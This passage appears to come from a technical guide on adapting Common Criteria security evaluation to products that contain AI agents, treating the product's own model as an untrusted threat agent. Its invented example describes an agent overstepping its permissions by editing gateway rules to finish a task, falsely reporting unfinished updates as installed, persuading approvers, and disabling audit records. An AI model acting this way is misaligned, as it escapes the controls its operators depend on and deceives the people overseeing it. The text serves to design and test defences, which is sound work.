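However, the rule protects only the profile's own threats. An author could add the threat that the model misuses its role, then add an assumption that it never does, and clause 10.6.1 would not forbid it. Clause 10.5.1 might, because it requires every environment that satisfies the profile to satisfy the security target too, and with the added assumption, an environment with a misbehaving model could satisfy the profile but not the target. The two clauses are hard to reconcile, so an evaluator would do better to object under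 clause 7.1.4 that the assumption is unrealistic.

**Demonstrable conformance** suits a redesigned product best. The profile describes a general problem, and the security target's author may solve it differently after justifying that the solution is equivalent or more restrictive. A product that divides administrators' powers among several roles could then conform to a profile that assumes trustworthy administrators.

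### Standards in preparation

Several standards bodies are working on AI, but none of the four main efforts clearly treats a product's own model as the attacker.

Project 26160 is the one most directly concerned with the Common Criteria. ISO/IEC began it on 3 February 2026. According to ISO/IEC, the project will explain how to apply the existing assurance requirements and evaluation steps to AI, and it also considers a new class of functional requirements. The summary does not specify a threat agent, so the project could still cover both outsiders and the model. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 (2026), the working group responsible for the standard, asked for a first working draft by 12 June, so the standard probably won't be finished soon.

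The same group is studying whether the concept of a target of evaluation fits AI. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *Liaison Statement* (2026) explains that the concept was built around a product on the customer's premises and may not fit cloud services or AI. The study could lead to a new definition of the target in the next revision. A security target author whose product depends on a supplier's hosted model has more to gain from that study than from any new functional requirement.

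The draft European standard prEN 18282 identifies its attacker most clearly. *Artificial intelligence*, from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (CEN/CLC), sets out cybersecurity measures for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, with the aim of making them resilient against "unauthorized third parties" who try to alter their behavior. The draft covers an outsider who hides instructions in a document for the model to read, but it treats the outsider as the threat agent and the model as the means. A model that exceeds its authority without anyone steering it falls outside the draft's aim. The nearest term in the draft is "model flaw", which refers to a weakness that is exploited, but the definition doesn't identify the model as the exploiter. CEN/CLC submitted the draft for comment in May 2026 and plans to publish the standard in January 2027.

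*Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (ICCC, 2026), scheduled for 1 October at the Common Criteria conference in Rome, describes a modular protection profile based on the same work and meant for machine learning systems of any kind. Its presenters take the AI-specific assets from prEN 18282 and examine them with ordinary vulnerability analysis and penetration testing, instead of concentrating on attacks against the model. The abstract names no threat agent, and the profile may well follow prEN 18282 in assuming that attackers are outsiders. Its emphasis on conventional testing would still suit an evaluation that treats the model as hostile, if someone added that threat to the profile.

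NIST's draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies the agency's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It is called a profile, but no laboratory evaluates products against it. Its three areas are securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attackers who use AI. The attackers in the third area are outsiders. The first area could include a model that acts against its owner, but the draft's summary doesn't mention one. NIST planned a fuller public draft for 2026.

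An author can therefore use this work for threats from outsiders but has to write the threat from the model without a published pattern.

### How an assumption removes an attack from the test plan

Evaluators search for weaknesses under AVA_VAN, the vulnerability analysis family in Part 3. The Common Criteria evaluators' manual, *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), describes the procedure. ISO/IEC published the new edition of Part 3 in May 2026.

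The evaluators collect possible weaknesses, discard those that don't apply, devise penetration tests for the rest, and rate the effort that a successful attack needs. This vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) has five levels. At AVA_VAN.1, which the network device profile requires, evaluators search only public sources. From AVA_VAN.2 up, they also study the security target, guidance and design documents, and at AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 they work through all the design evidence methodically. If the model can find previously unknown flaws, evaluators need to do more than search for published ones.

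Assumptions affect the evaluation at three points, the first of which is the construction of the test environment. Under the Common Criteria methodology, evaluators should make sure that the relevant environment objectives hold there, such as a single point of connection to a network. A laboratory that follows this advice for an "isolated" agent may build a test network without the package server through which OpenAI's agents reached the internet. It would then fail to test an indirect path that exists at the customer's site.

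Evaluators next decide which weaknesses to test. They may exclude a weakness if something in the environment prevents an attacker from using it. For example, restricted physical access can rule out tampering. If the security target assumes that only trustworthy people have administrator accounts, evaluators may likewise exclude attacks that start from an administrator account, even if an AI agent has one.

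An assumption can also affect how evaluators rate an attack. They may conclude that the attacker never has enough access, for instance because guards patrol the building, and treat the attack as impossible however skilled the attacker is.

The evaluators have to record why they excluded a weakness. A buyer of an agent product could ask the developer for the list of attacks that the evaluators excluded because of the environment, and check each reason against what the agent can do. The buyer would probably learn more from this than from the certificate.

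Once the author has removed the false assumption and named the model as a threat agent, these attacks return to the plan. The methodology already describes many that suit an agent:

- using a compiler, debugger or developer's tool left on the target
- filling the audit log or flooding the console with alarms
- stopping the audit process, or delaying an alert until the attack has succeeded
- tricking a trusted program into changing a protected file.

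An evaluation authority can also give laboratories a list of weaknesses often found in a type of product. A list for agents would help more than another general warning about AI, because laboratories could base a test on each entry.

Evaluators can also question what the product requires of people. They treat guidance as unreasonable if it is unduly onerous, so they have grounds to object if it requires one administrator to study 50 approval requests every night.

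### One attack rated for two attackers

In the maintenance product described earlier, a gateway checks every command from the agent. If evaluators discover that one kind of malformed request makes the gateway skip its rules and run whatever command follows, they have to decide whether the attackers named in the security target could carry out the attack.

The Common Criteria methodology gives points for five factors. A higher total means a more demanding attack.

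| Points | Attack potential needed | Levels the target can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to 3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | All five |

The outsider in this example needs about a month to find the flaw and build the attack. The work requires expert skill, knowledge of the gateway's request format (which the developer shares only under a confidentiality agreement), and several days inside the company's network. The outsider also has to write an extensive program to generate malformed requests, and this program counts as specialised equipment.

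The model already sends requests to the gateway all day. It is reasonable to assume that it can find the flaw within a day, since Engadget reported that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in five hours.

An evaluator can rate the model's attack by counting everything the attack requires, or by counting only what this model would still have to obtain. The values are illustrative, but the methodology sets the points for each.

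| Factor | Outsider | Model: everything required | Model: only what it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to one month: 4 | Up to one day: 0 | 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the target | Restricted: 3 | Restricted: 3 | 0 |
| Opportunity | Moderate: 4 | Unlimited: 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 | 0 |
| **Total** | **21, High** | **13, Enhanced-Basic** | **0, Basic** |

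Suppose the security target includes AVA_VAN.3. If it lists only outsiders as threat agents, the product passes, and the evaluators report the gateway's flaw as a residual vulnerability, meaning a weakness beyond the reach of the assumed attackers. If it lists the model as a threat agent, the same flaw makes the product fail under either method.

The methodology's wording fits the first method better, because it refers to what an attack requires. But under the same methodology, expertise matters less once somebody has made an attack tool that anyone can use. A model with expert skills is rather like such a tool, so an evaluator could defend either column.

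The author can avoid most of this dispute by choosing AVA_VAN.5, where all three totals lead to failure, though that level requires a much more thorough analysis. A developer who can afford only AVA_VAN.3 should agree on the rating method with the evaluation authority before work begins. The methodology allows this, since it describes its point values as "not mathematically proven" and lets an authority require another approach.

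### Where a table for human attackers does not fit

**Time.** The table gives 19 points to an attack that takes more than six months. If one person would need seven months to search a program for a flaw, 300 copies of a model, each working at that person's speed, could finish in less than a day, provided the work divides evenly. The score for time would fall from 19 points to zero, although the total work is the same.

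Delays that the target itself imposes are more reliable. In the methodology's example, users choose a pass number of at least four digits, without repeats or simple sequences. In the worst case there are 5,026 possibilities, so an attacker needs 2,513 guesses on average. Each terminal locks after six failures, which limits an attacker to about 60 guesses an hour. At that rate, the average attack takes 42 hours. Better reasoning doesn't raise this limit, but a model may be able to spread its guesses across terminals. With 50 terminals, it could make 3,000 guesses an hour and succeed in about 50 minutes on average. The developer should therefore count failures for each account rather than each terminal.

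**Expertise.** An attack that needs two separate fields, such as cryptography and hardware, gets eight points instead of six because the attacker has to bring several experts together. One model may know both fields well enough, in which case the two extra points measure a difficulty it doesn't have.

The points for **knowledge of the target** depend on how closely the developer guards the information. Design details known to only a few people are worth 11 points. If the developer gives those details to a coding assistant, and the product's agent can reach the assistant's files or notes, keeping them secret may give no protection. Before the evaluators give any points for secrecy, the author should list what the model can read.

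**Opportunity** measures how long an attacker needs access and how many samples of the product the attack uses up. An outsider who needs two months of access gets ten points for opportunity, but an agent that runs continuously already has that access. The author can shorten the agent's opportunity through the product's design. In the methodology's example, an attack that takes two weeks is impossible against a key that changes every week. Clearing the agent's memory and working folder after each task could have a similar effect, but only if the agent has nowhere else to leave notes for its next task.

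The table gives no points for motivation, so the author doesn't need to establish what the model wants. The methodology does allow a profile's author to describe motivation separately, but an author who wrote that the model has little motivation to attack would be assuming *G* again in different words.

Evaluators have to document each test so that another evaluator could repeat it and get an equivalent result. But a model may attack in one run and behave well in the next, as GPT-6 Astra did in AISI's simulation. If a model attempts an attack in 1% of runs, a laboratory needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

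For a target that treats its model as untrusted, evaluators can avoid this problem by replacing the model with an attack program that has the same account, tools and network access. The program sends the malformed request every time, so a single run shows whether the gateway withstands it. The evaluators can also let a capable model look for new attacks from that account and turn any it finds into fixed tests. They can't use this approach to check whether a model that serves as a security function gives the right answers, because that requires many runs and a statistical claim.

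The methodology warns that several weaknesses that each appear hard to exploit may together lower overall resistance, because one can make another easier to exploit. The test plan for an agent that keeps trying different combinations should include such combinations.

ISO/IEC is developing a separate table, project 25959, for deep learning systems that recognise images, such as those for faces or traffic. The ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 statement lists no equivalent for agents. Until one exists, each laboratory and authority will have to settle the points for itself, so two laboratories could rate the same attack differently.

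### After a change of model

Suppliers often replace models, but a certificate covers only an identified version of the target. The requirements for replacing a model depend on where the author placed it in the security target.

| Placement | Is the product still the certified version? | What has to be done again |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the target, assumed trustworthy | Yes | The buyer has to judge whether the assumption suits the new model |
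| Outside the target, untrusted | Yes | Attacks through every interface that the model can reach, if it is more capable |
| Inside the target, untrusted | No | The same attacks, with evidence that the security functions have not changed |
| Security function | No | Tests of every requirement that depends on the model's output |

The first row is the most misleading, because the certificate stays formally valid even after the supplier installs a completely different model, since the evaluators never examined the old one. In the second row, a formally valid certificate can also be outdated as evidence, because the laboratory may have rated the attacks assuming a weaker model.

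Certification schemes generally accept minor changes based on the developer's own impact analysis and require a new evaluation for major ones. A developer with an untrusted model inside the target could argue that replacing the model is a minor change, because the requirements hold whatever any model does. That argument is sound for a fixed rule such as "the gateway refuses unlisted addresses", but weaker for the claim that the model can't take over the gateway, because that claim depends on how good the new model is at finding flaws.

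This review can start from the evaluators' report, which has to record the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment needed to exploit each residual vulnerability. When a new model arrives, evaluators can recalculate those ratings before they search for new vulnerabilities. Suppose an attack was rated at 15 points, seven of them because the old model needed two months to develop it. If the new model needs a day, the rating falls to eight and the product would fail at every level.

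The evaluators should then check what else changed with the replacement. The new model may accept images, run code or call other services, any of which could let it change something that the security target assumes it cannot. A security target that describes the threat agent by its capability, such as "any model with High attack potential and the access listed below", doesn't need rewriting for each release, although somebody still has to check that the new model doesn't exceed that description.

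Including a hosted model inside the boundary raises a further problem. Evaluators have to confirm that the product they test has the same unique reference as the one in the security target. If the supplier changes the model without changing its name, nobody can confirm this, and the customer can't tell whether the certified version is still running. The security target's author has to get a fixed version that the supplier promises to keep available, or leave the model outside the boundary and treat it as untrusted.

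With a fixed model version, the owner may have to keep using a model with known weaknesses while the developer waits for a new certificate. If a product has to follow its supplier's model releases, keeping the model out of the security functions seems to be the only practical option.

### When models write the code and the evidence

In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic stated that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. The figure is Anthropic's own and concerns its own software, but a router or gateway developer who works in a similar way could end up with a model writing the security functions meant to restrain it.

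The Common Criteria covers development in its life-cycle support (ALC) class of assurance requirements. Several ALC families need to be reinterpreted when a model does part of the development work.

| Family | What it covers | What to settle for a model |
|---|---|---|
| ALC_DVS, development security | Protection of the design and code at the development site, including the choice of staff | Which files the model can read and change, since the developer can't vet it like an employee |
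| ALC_CMC, configuration management | Who may change the product, and how changes are accepted | Whether a person approves the model's changes to the security functions |
| ALC_CMS, configuration scope | Which items the developer keeps under version control | Whether the list includes the model's version and instructions |
| ALC_TAT, tools and techniques | Whether the development tools are well defined | Whether the model counts as a tool or as a programmer |
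| ALC_FLR, flaw remediation | How the developer receives and corrects reports of flaws | Whether the model can close a report about its own work |

The highest level of ALC_CMC requires that the person who accepts an item is not the person who developed it. If one copy of a model writes the gateway's code and another copy accepts it, the developer meets the wording of this rule but defeats its purpose, for the reasons given earlier about copies. The developer should have a person accept the change, or at least a reviewer it can show to be independent.

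For ALC_TAT, it makes more sense to treat the model as a programmer than as a compiler, because a compiler translates source code by fixed rules, while an instruction in English has no single correct translation into code. The evaluators can then apply their usual checks to the code the model writes. Under the methodology, evaluators at the higher levels can also examine which libraries the compiler links into the program, in case these introduce a back door. This check is more valuable if a model may add libraries on its own.

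A small enforcement layer makes these duties manageable. Few companies can have people review every line a model writes for a large product, but a company can probably have people review a gateway of a few thousand lines. The developer can let the model write the rest, as long as the evaluated design treats that code as untrusted.

Design descriptions, developer tests and guidance are also evidence, and models can write all of them. Evaluators often find errors by noticing that two documents disagree. If a model writes the code, then its description and tests, all three can agree and still contain the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence. This is less of a problem for tests that the evaluators devise themselves, because those compare the running product with its requirements. A laboratory with limited time should spend less of it comparing documents and more on such tests.

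Laboratories may want to use models too, and the Common Criteria methodology helps to decide where by distinguishing kinds of work. To "check" something, evaluators make a simple comparison that needs no expertise, such as confirming that every threat is addressed in the security target. A model can do much of this, with a person reviewing samples. To "examine" something, evaluators have to analyse it with their own expertise, and to "determine" something they have to reach a conclusion independently, so a laboratory can't do either by copying a model's opinion into its report.

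Evaluators can best use an AI model to search for vulnerabilities. They can repeat any attack it finds, so they don't need to trust the model. A report that there are no attacks gives them nothing to repeat, and the model may have missed one or, if it is the same model as the one in the product, may have a reason to leave one out. Laboratories can therefore accept the attacks a model finds as evidence, but should not shorten their own search when it finds none.

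Evaluators who use a model should also control what they send to it. Confidential design documents raise the rating of attacks only while attackers can't see them, and evaluators who send them to a supplier's model may be giving them to the adversary the product has to withstand. A laboratory can avoid this risk by running a different model on its own machines. It should keep the model's version, instructions and full output with the test records, because the methodology requires enough detail to reconstruct the work later.

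## A worked example: one security target before and after

Fennick is an invented product, and every figure about it is invented too. It installs software updates overnight on a company's 60 application servers, and it has seven parts:

- a model in a supplier's data centre, which Fennick calls over the internet
- a runtime, the program that sends logs and update notices to the model and runs the tool calls that come back
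- a virtual machine in the company's server room, which holds the runtime and gives its service account administrator rights so that it can install the tools it needs
- a gateway that checks each request for an application server against a file of rules
- a credential store with the passwords for the servers
- an audit server that collects the records
- a human approver, the engineer on duty, who has to agree before the gateway passes on a risky request such as restarting a database.

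In the first design, the gateway runs as a second program in the same virtual machine as the runtime. This saves a machine and looks harmless to a developer who is thinking about outside attackers.

### The conventional version

A conventional author draws the boundary around the runtime and the gateway, because the developer wrote both, and puts everything else, including the model, in the environment. CCMB's clause on third-party components supplies the objective that the model works as intended. The security target claims conformance to no protection profile. It maps threats directly to functional requirements, as ND iTC does.

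The author lists three threats:

- **T.FORGED_REQUEST:** An outsider on the company's network sends the gateway false requests to change the software on a server.
- **T.FALSE_UPDATE:** An outsider replaces an update with a doctored one before Fennick installs it.
- **T.RECORD_LOSS:** An outsider alters audit records on their way to the audit server to hide a break-in.

The requirements that address them are sensible. The gateway authenticates every sender before doing anything else for it (FIA_UAU.2), checks the signature on each update (a requirement the author defines), and sends its records over a protected channel (FTP_ITC.1). Only administrators can change the gateway's rules (FMT_MTD.1).

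The author also makes eight assumptions. Five adapt ND iTC's wording, and the other three cover the model, the audit server and the approver. For each assumption, the table shows whether the model has any means of changing the assumed fact, and whether that fact holds only as long as the model behaves well.

| Assumption | Can the model alter it? | Does it depend on the model's conduct? | What to do with it |
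|---|---|---|---|
| A.TRUSTED_ADMIN: Whoever administers the gateway or the virtual machine is competent and not malicious | Yes, its service account is an administrator | Yes | Restate as a threat, and keep for people |
| A.MODEL_AS_INTENDED: The supplier's model works as intended | Yes, the assumption is about the model itself | Yes | Restate as a threat |
| A.ISOLATION: The virtualisation system confines the software in the virtual machine | Only if it finds a flaw | No | Turn into a requirement |
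| A.CREDENTIALS: The server passwords are safe where they are stored | Yes, the runtime fetches them into the virtual machine, where the service account can read them | Yes | Turn into a requirement |
| A.AUDIT: The audit server holds a complete record | Yes, by stopping the program that sends the records | Yes | Turn into a requirement |
| A.UPDATES: An administrator regularly updates Fennick and its platform | Yes, the agent does this work and reports on it | Yes | Keep, but have a person do the work |
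| A.APPROVER: The approver understands each request and refuses harmful ones | Yes, it writes the description that the approver reads | Yes | Keep, but have the gateway write the description |
| A.PHYSICAL: The equipment is in a locked room | No | No | Keep |

The model can alter six of the eight facts outright, and a seventh if it finds a flaw in the virtualisation system. Two assumptions become threats, three become requirements and three remain assumptions, though only A.PHYSICAL can keep its original wording.

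None of the eight assumptions is circular yet, because the conventional version lists no threat from the model. If the author added the threat "the agent misuses its access" and changed nothing else, the six assumptions with "yes" in both columns would become circular whenever the author used them to counter that threat.

A.TRUSTED_ADMIN also violates clause 7.1.4, which forbids assumptions about the target's own behaviour. The runtime is part of the target and uses the service account, so the assumption is partly about how the target behaves. An evaluator can find this by asking for a list of every account with administrator rights, including those that no person uses.

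### Changing the product first

The developer has to redesign Fennick before the author can truthfully claim anything new in the security target. If the author only edited the target to name the agent as a threat agent, the old product would fail, because the service account can change the rules file.

In the new design, the gateway and the credential store run together on a small, separate machine. The virtual machine gets a dedicated host whose only network cable leads to the gateway, so all the agent's traffic has to pass through the gateway, including its calls to the supplier's model. People manage the gateway through a separate network port.

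The gateway accepts five kinds of request from the agent: list the software on a server, read a log, install an update from the approved list, restart a service, and call the supplier's model. The agent can't send a command of its own or ask for an older version of a program. The gateway logs in to the servers itself, so the passwords never reach the agent. It also sends the audit records and builds the approval screen from the request.

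The dedicated host addresses A.ISOLATION. An agent that breaks out of its virtual machine gains only a computer with nothing else on it, and still has to get past the gateway. The developer therefore doesn't need evidence from the maker of the virtualisation system, but each customer has to provide an extra host. If a customer wants to run other software on that host, the developer would need something like the composite evaluation described earlier.

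The service account keeps its administrator rights on the virtual machine, but these no longer matter to the argument because the author now treats everything on that machine as hostile.

The new target is the whole gateway machine, with its hardware, operating system, rules and credential store. The author calls it "Fennick Gateway" and states on the first page that the model, the runtime and their host are outside the target, and that the gateway doesn't check the meaning of anything the agent writes for people to read.

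Under Part 2 of the Common Criteria, a target can exchange data with a "trusted IT product", which the evaluation assumes to enforce its own security requirements correctly, or with an untrusted one. The conventional version in effect treated the model as trusted without any evaluation to support that. The revised version treats both the model and the runtime as untrusted.

### The revised threats and requirements

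The author first describes the new threat agent: "The agent is the supplier's model together with everything that runs on its host, including code that the model writes. It fully controls that host, can contact the gateway at any time, and has High attack potential."

The three threats from outsiders stay, and the author adds three in the standard's form of agent, action and asset:

- **T.AGENT_RULES:** The agent changes, deletes or replaces the gateway's rules or accounts.
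- **T.AGENT_SERVERS:** The agent makes a change that the rules don't permit to the software or data on an application server, either through the gateway or with a stolen password.
- **T.AGENT_RECORDS:** The agent alters, deletes or prevents the audit records of its own requests.

The next table gives the main requirements in plain words. The catalogue's dependencies add a few more, such as the requirement to list the gateway's management functions (FMT_SMF.1).

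| Requirement | What it says for Fennick Gateway | Threats it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| FMT_SMR.2 | There are four roles: rule administrator, approver, auditor and agent. An agent account can hold only the agent role, and no person can hold two of the others | All three |
| FIA_USB.1 | Every session carries a mark, "person" or "agent", which nobody can change while the session lasts | All three |
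| FDP_ACC.2 and FDP_ACF.1 | An agent session can make only the five kinds of request, and only for the servers listed for it | Rules, servers |
| FDP_IFC.2 and FDP_IFF.1 | Nothing passes between the agent's cable and another network unless the gateway sends it to carry out an accepted request | Servers, records |
| FMT_MTD.1 | Only rule administrators can change the rules and accounts | Rules |
| FIA_UAU.4 and FIA_UAU.6 | A person has to enter a fresh single-use code for each rule change and each approval | Rules, servers |
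| FAU_GEN.1, FAU_GEN.2 and FAU_STG.2 | The gateway records every request with the account that made it, and protects the records until it has sent them | Records |
| FPT_FLS.1 | If the rule check or the recording fails, the gateway accepts nothing from the agent | All three |

The catalogue often offers a weaker alternative that would be enough for an ordinary product. FDP_ACC.1, for example, covers only the operations that the author lists. If the author forgets one, such as renaming a rules file, no access policy applies to it. FDP_ACC.2 requires a policy for every operation between the target's subjects and objects, so an agent shouldn't be able to find one that the policy misses.

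The level of auditing matters for the same reason. At the Common Criteria's "minimal" level, the suggested records for FDP_ACF.1 include only successful requests, so the agent could make 500 failed attempts to change the rules and none would have to be recorded under that requirement. The "basic" level includes all requests. The author chooses "basic" and adds the old and new text of every changed rule, a detail the catalogue otherwise associates with its highest level.

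FDP_ACF.1 also depends on FMT_MSA.3, which lets the author choose permissive or restrictive default values. With restrictive defaults, the agent has no permissions on a server the company buys next year until a rule administrator grants some.

FMT_MTD.1 protects what the standard calls TSF data, the information that the security functions use to make decisions. Part 2 gives entries in an access control list as an example, so the gateway's rules qualify. An author who treated the rules as an ordinary file could protect them with requirements meant for users' documents.

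The assurance requirements include ADV_ARC.1 and also AVA_VAN.5, which is there to match the agent's High attack potential. AVA_VAN.5 would probably cost too much for the whole of Fennick, but it may be affordable for one small machine with five kinds of request.

### The assumptions that remain

The revised version has six assumptions, each with someone responsible for it.

| Assumption | Who keeps it true |
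|---|---|
| The gateway and the agent's host are in a locked room, and the host's only network connection is the cable to the gateway | The site manager, who checks the cabling after any work in the room |
| The people who hold roles on the gateway are competent and not malicious, keep their login devices away from the agent, and write the rules without a model's help | The head of IT operations |
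| A rule administrator receives the developer's security notices directly and updates the gateway within seven days | A named rule administrator |
| The audit server keeps every record it receives, and an auditor reads its alerts | The auditor |
| The supplier keeps confidential the text that the gateway sends to it | The supplier, under contract |
| Approvers read each request before they agree to it | The head of IT operations, who sometimes inserts a request that they should refuse |

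The first assumption extends A.PHYSICAL to require that the agent has no way around the gateway, so a technician who plugs in a second cable would defeat the design. The host must also have no wireless card, and nobody may connect its separate management port to the company's network.

Under the stopping rule, the first four assumptions can stay outside the target, because the agent can't alter them and they don't depend on its behavior. The fifth can too, but only if the supplier keeps its models away from the systems that store customers' text. The last is still weak, because an approver who reads the agent's explanation next to the real request may believe the explanation.

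The author can limit the damage by using the two weaker assumptions only where they are needed. The argument against T.AGENT_RULES depends on neither, since the agent cannot request a rule change and nobody can approve one for it.

### The agent changes the gateway's rules

At 2 a.m., the gateway blocks an update because the package isn't on the approved list. The agent still has a task to finish, so it tries to add the package to the list, and it may have no other aim.

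In the conventional version, the service account opens the rules file, adds a line and restarts the gateway. FMT_MTD.1 allows only administrators to change the rules, and the service account is an administrator, so the product has met its requirement. Unless the agent tampers with it, the audit record shows a change made by an authorised account.

A laboratory would have tested the same requirement by trying to change the rules without logging in and then from an ordinary account. The gateway would have refused both attempts, and the product would have passed. An evaluator who noticed what the service account could do would have had grounds to exclude the attack, because A.TRUSTED_ADMIN rules it out.

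In the revised version, the agent has no rules file to open. It can only send data to the gateway, and the security target gives evaluators a reason to test what happens when it does. They can replace the model with an attack program that has full control of the agent's host.

| Test | What it checks | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Send a rule change with the agent's login, through the agent's cable and then through the management port | FMT_MTD.1 and FDP_ACF.1 | The gateway refuses and records both attempts |
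| Ask for the rule administrator role, then try to create an account that has it | FMT_SMR.2 | The gateway refuses and records both attempts |
| Send a code that a rule administrator has already used | FIA_UAU.4 | The gateway rejects the code |
| Send malformed requests designed to crash or take over the gateway | Self-protection | The rules stay unchanged, and no request skips them |
| Cut the gateway's power and send requests while it restarts | Secure start-up | The gateway accepts nothing until it has loaded its rules |
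| Disconnect the audit server and fill the gateway's own storage with records | FPT_FLS.1 | The gateway stops accepting requests from the agent |
| Put text that looks like a rule into a package name or an explanation, then open it on the management screen | Non-bypassability | The gateway displays the text and doesn't act on it |

Evaluators can finish the first three tests in an afternoon. The fourth is open-ended and would probably take most of the time that AVA_VAN.5 requires. If they find a malformed request that changes a rule, and an attacker with High attack potential could use it, the product fails. The old gateway could have had the same flaw, but it would hardly have mattered there because the agent could already edit the file.

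The last test is easy to leave out because the agent never accesses the rules directly. It relies on a person with the right role to open something it wrote. The developer should also check what else the management screen reads, such as imported rule templates and saved configurations, and make sure the agent can't write to any of it.

### What the revised version still does not cover

The agent has to read server logs and send text to the supplier's model, so the gateway can't keep the contents of those logs from the supplier. Part 2 of the Common Criteria includes requirements for limiting hidden channels (FDP_IFF.3) and monitoring them (FDP_IFF.6). The security target omits both because the agent doesn't need a hidden channel; it can put anything it has read into an ordinary request to the supplier. It makes more sense for the rules to exclude logs that contain customer data.

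The revised version also offers little protection against persuasion. The agent can write in its morning report that the approved list is too strict and causes failed updates, and a rule administrator may then widen the list. This would violate no requirement, because an authorised person made the change with a fresh code. An auditor will at least be able to see the old and new rules in the record.

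The agent can also do harm within its permissions. A genuine, signed update on the approved list may contain a fault that stops the payroll software, and the agent could install it, deliberately or carelessly, on every server it manages. The rules can limit installation to ten servers an hour, so if staff notice within half an hour and disconnect the agent, the fault reaches about five servers instead of 60. The gateway could also save a copy of each server before an update. CCMB counts frequent backups as a way to mitigate a threat, so the author could claim that the company can restore its servers.

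The agent can also do harm by failing to act. Suppose it leaves server 14 without updates for three months and reports every morning that all updates are installed. It has broken no rule, and the audit records contain no forbidden request. No functional requirement can make the agent do its job, but the gateway can query each server for its software versions and send the list directly to a person, who will see that server 14 is out of date.
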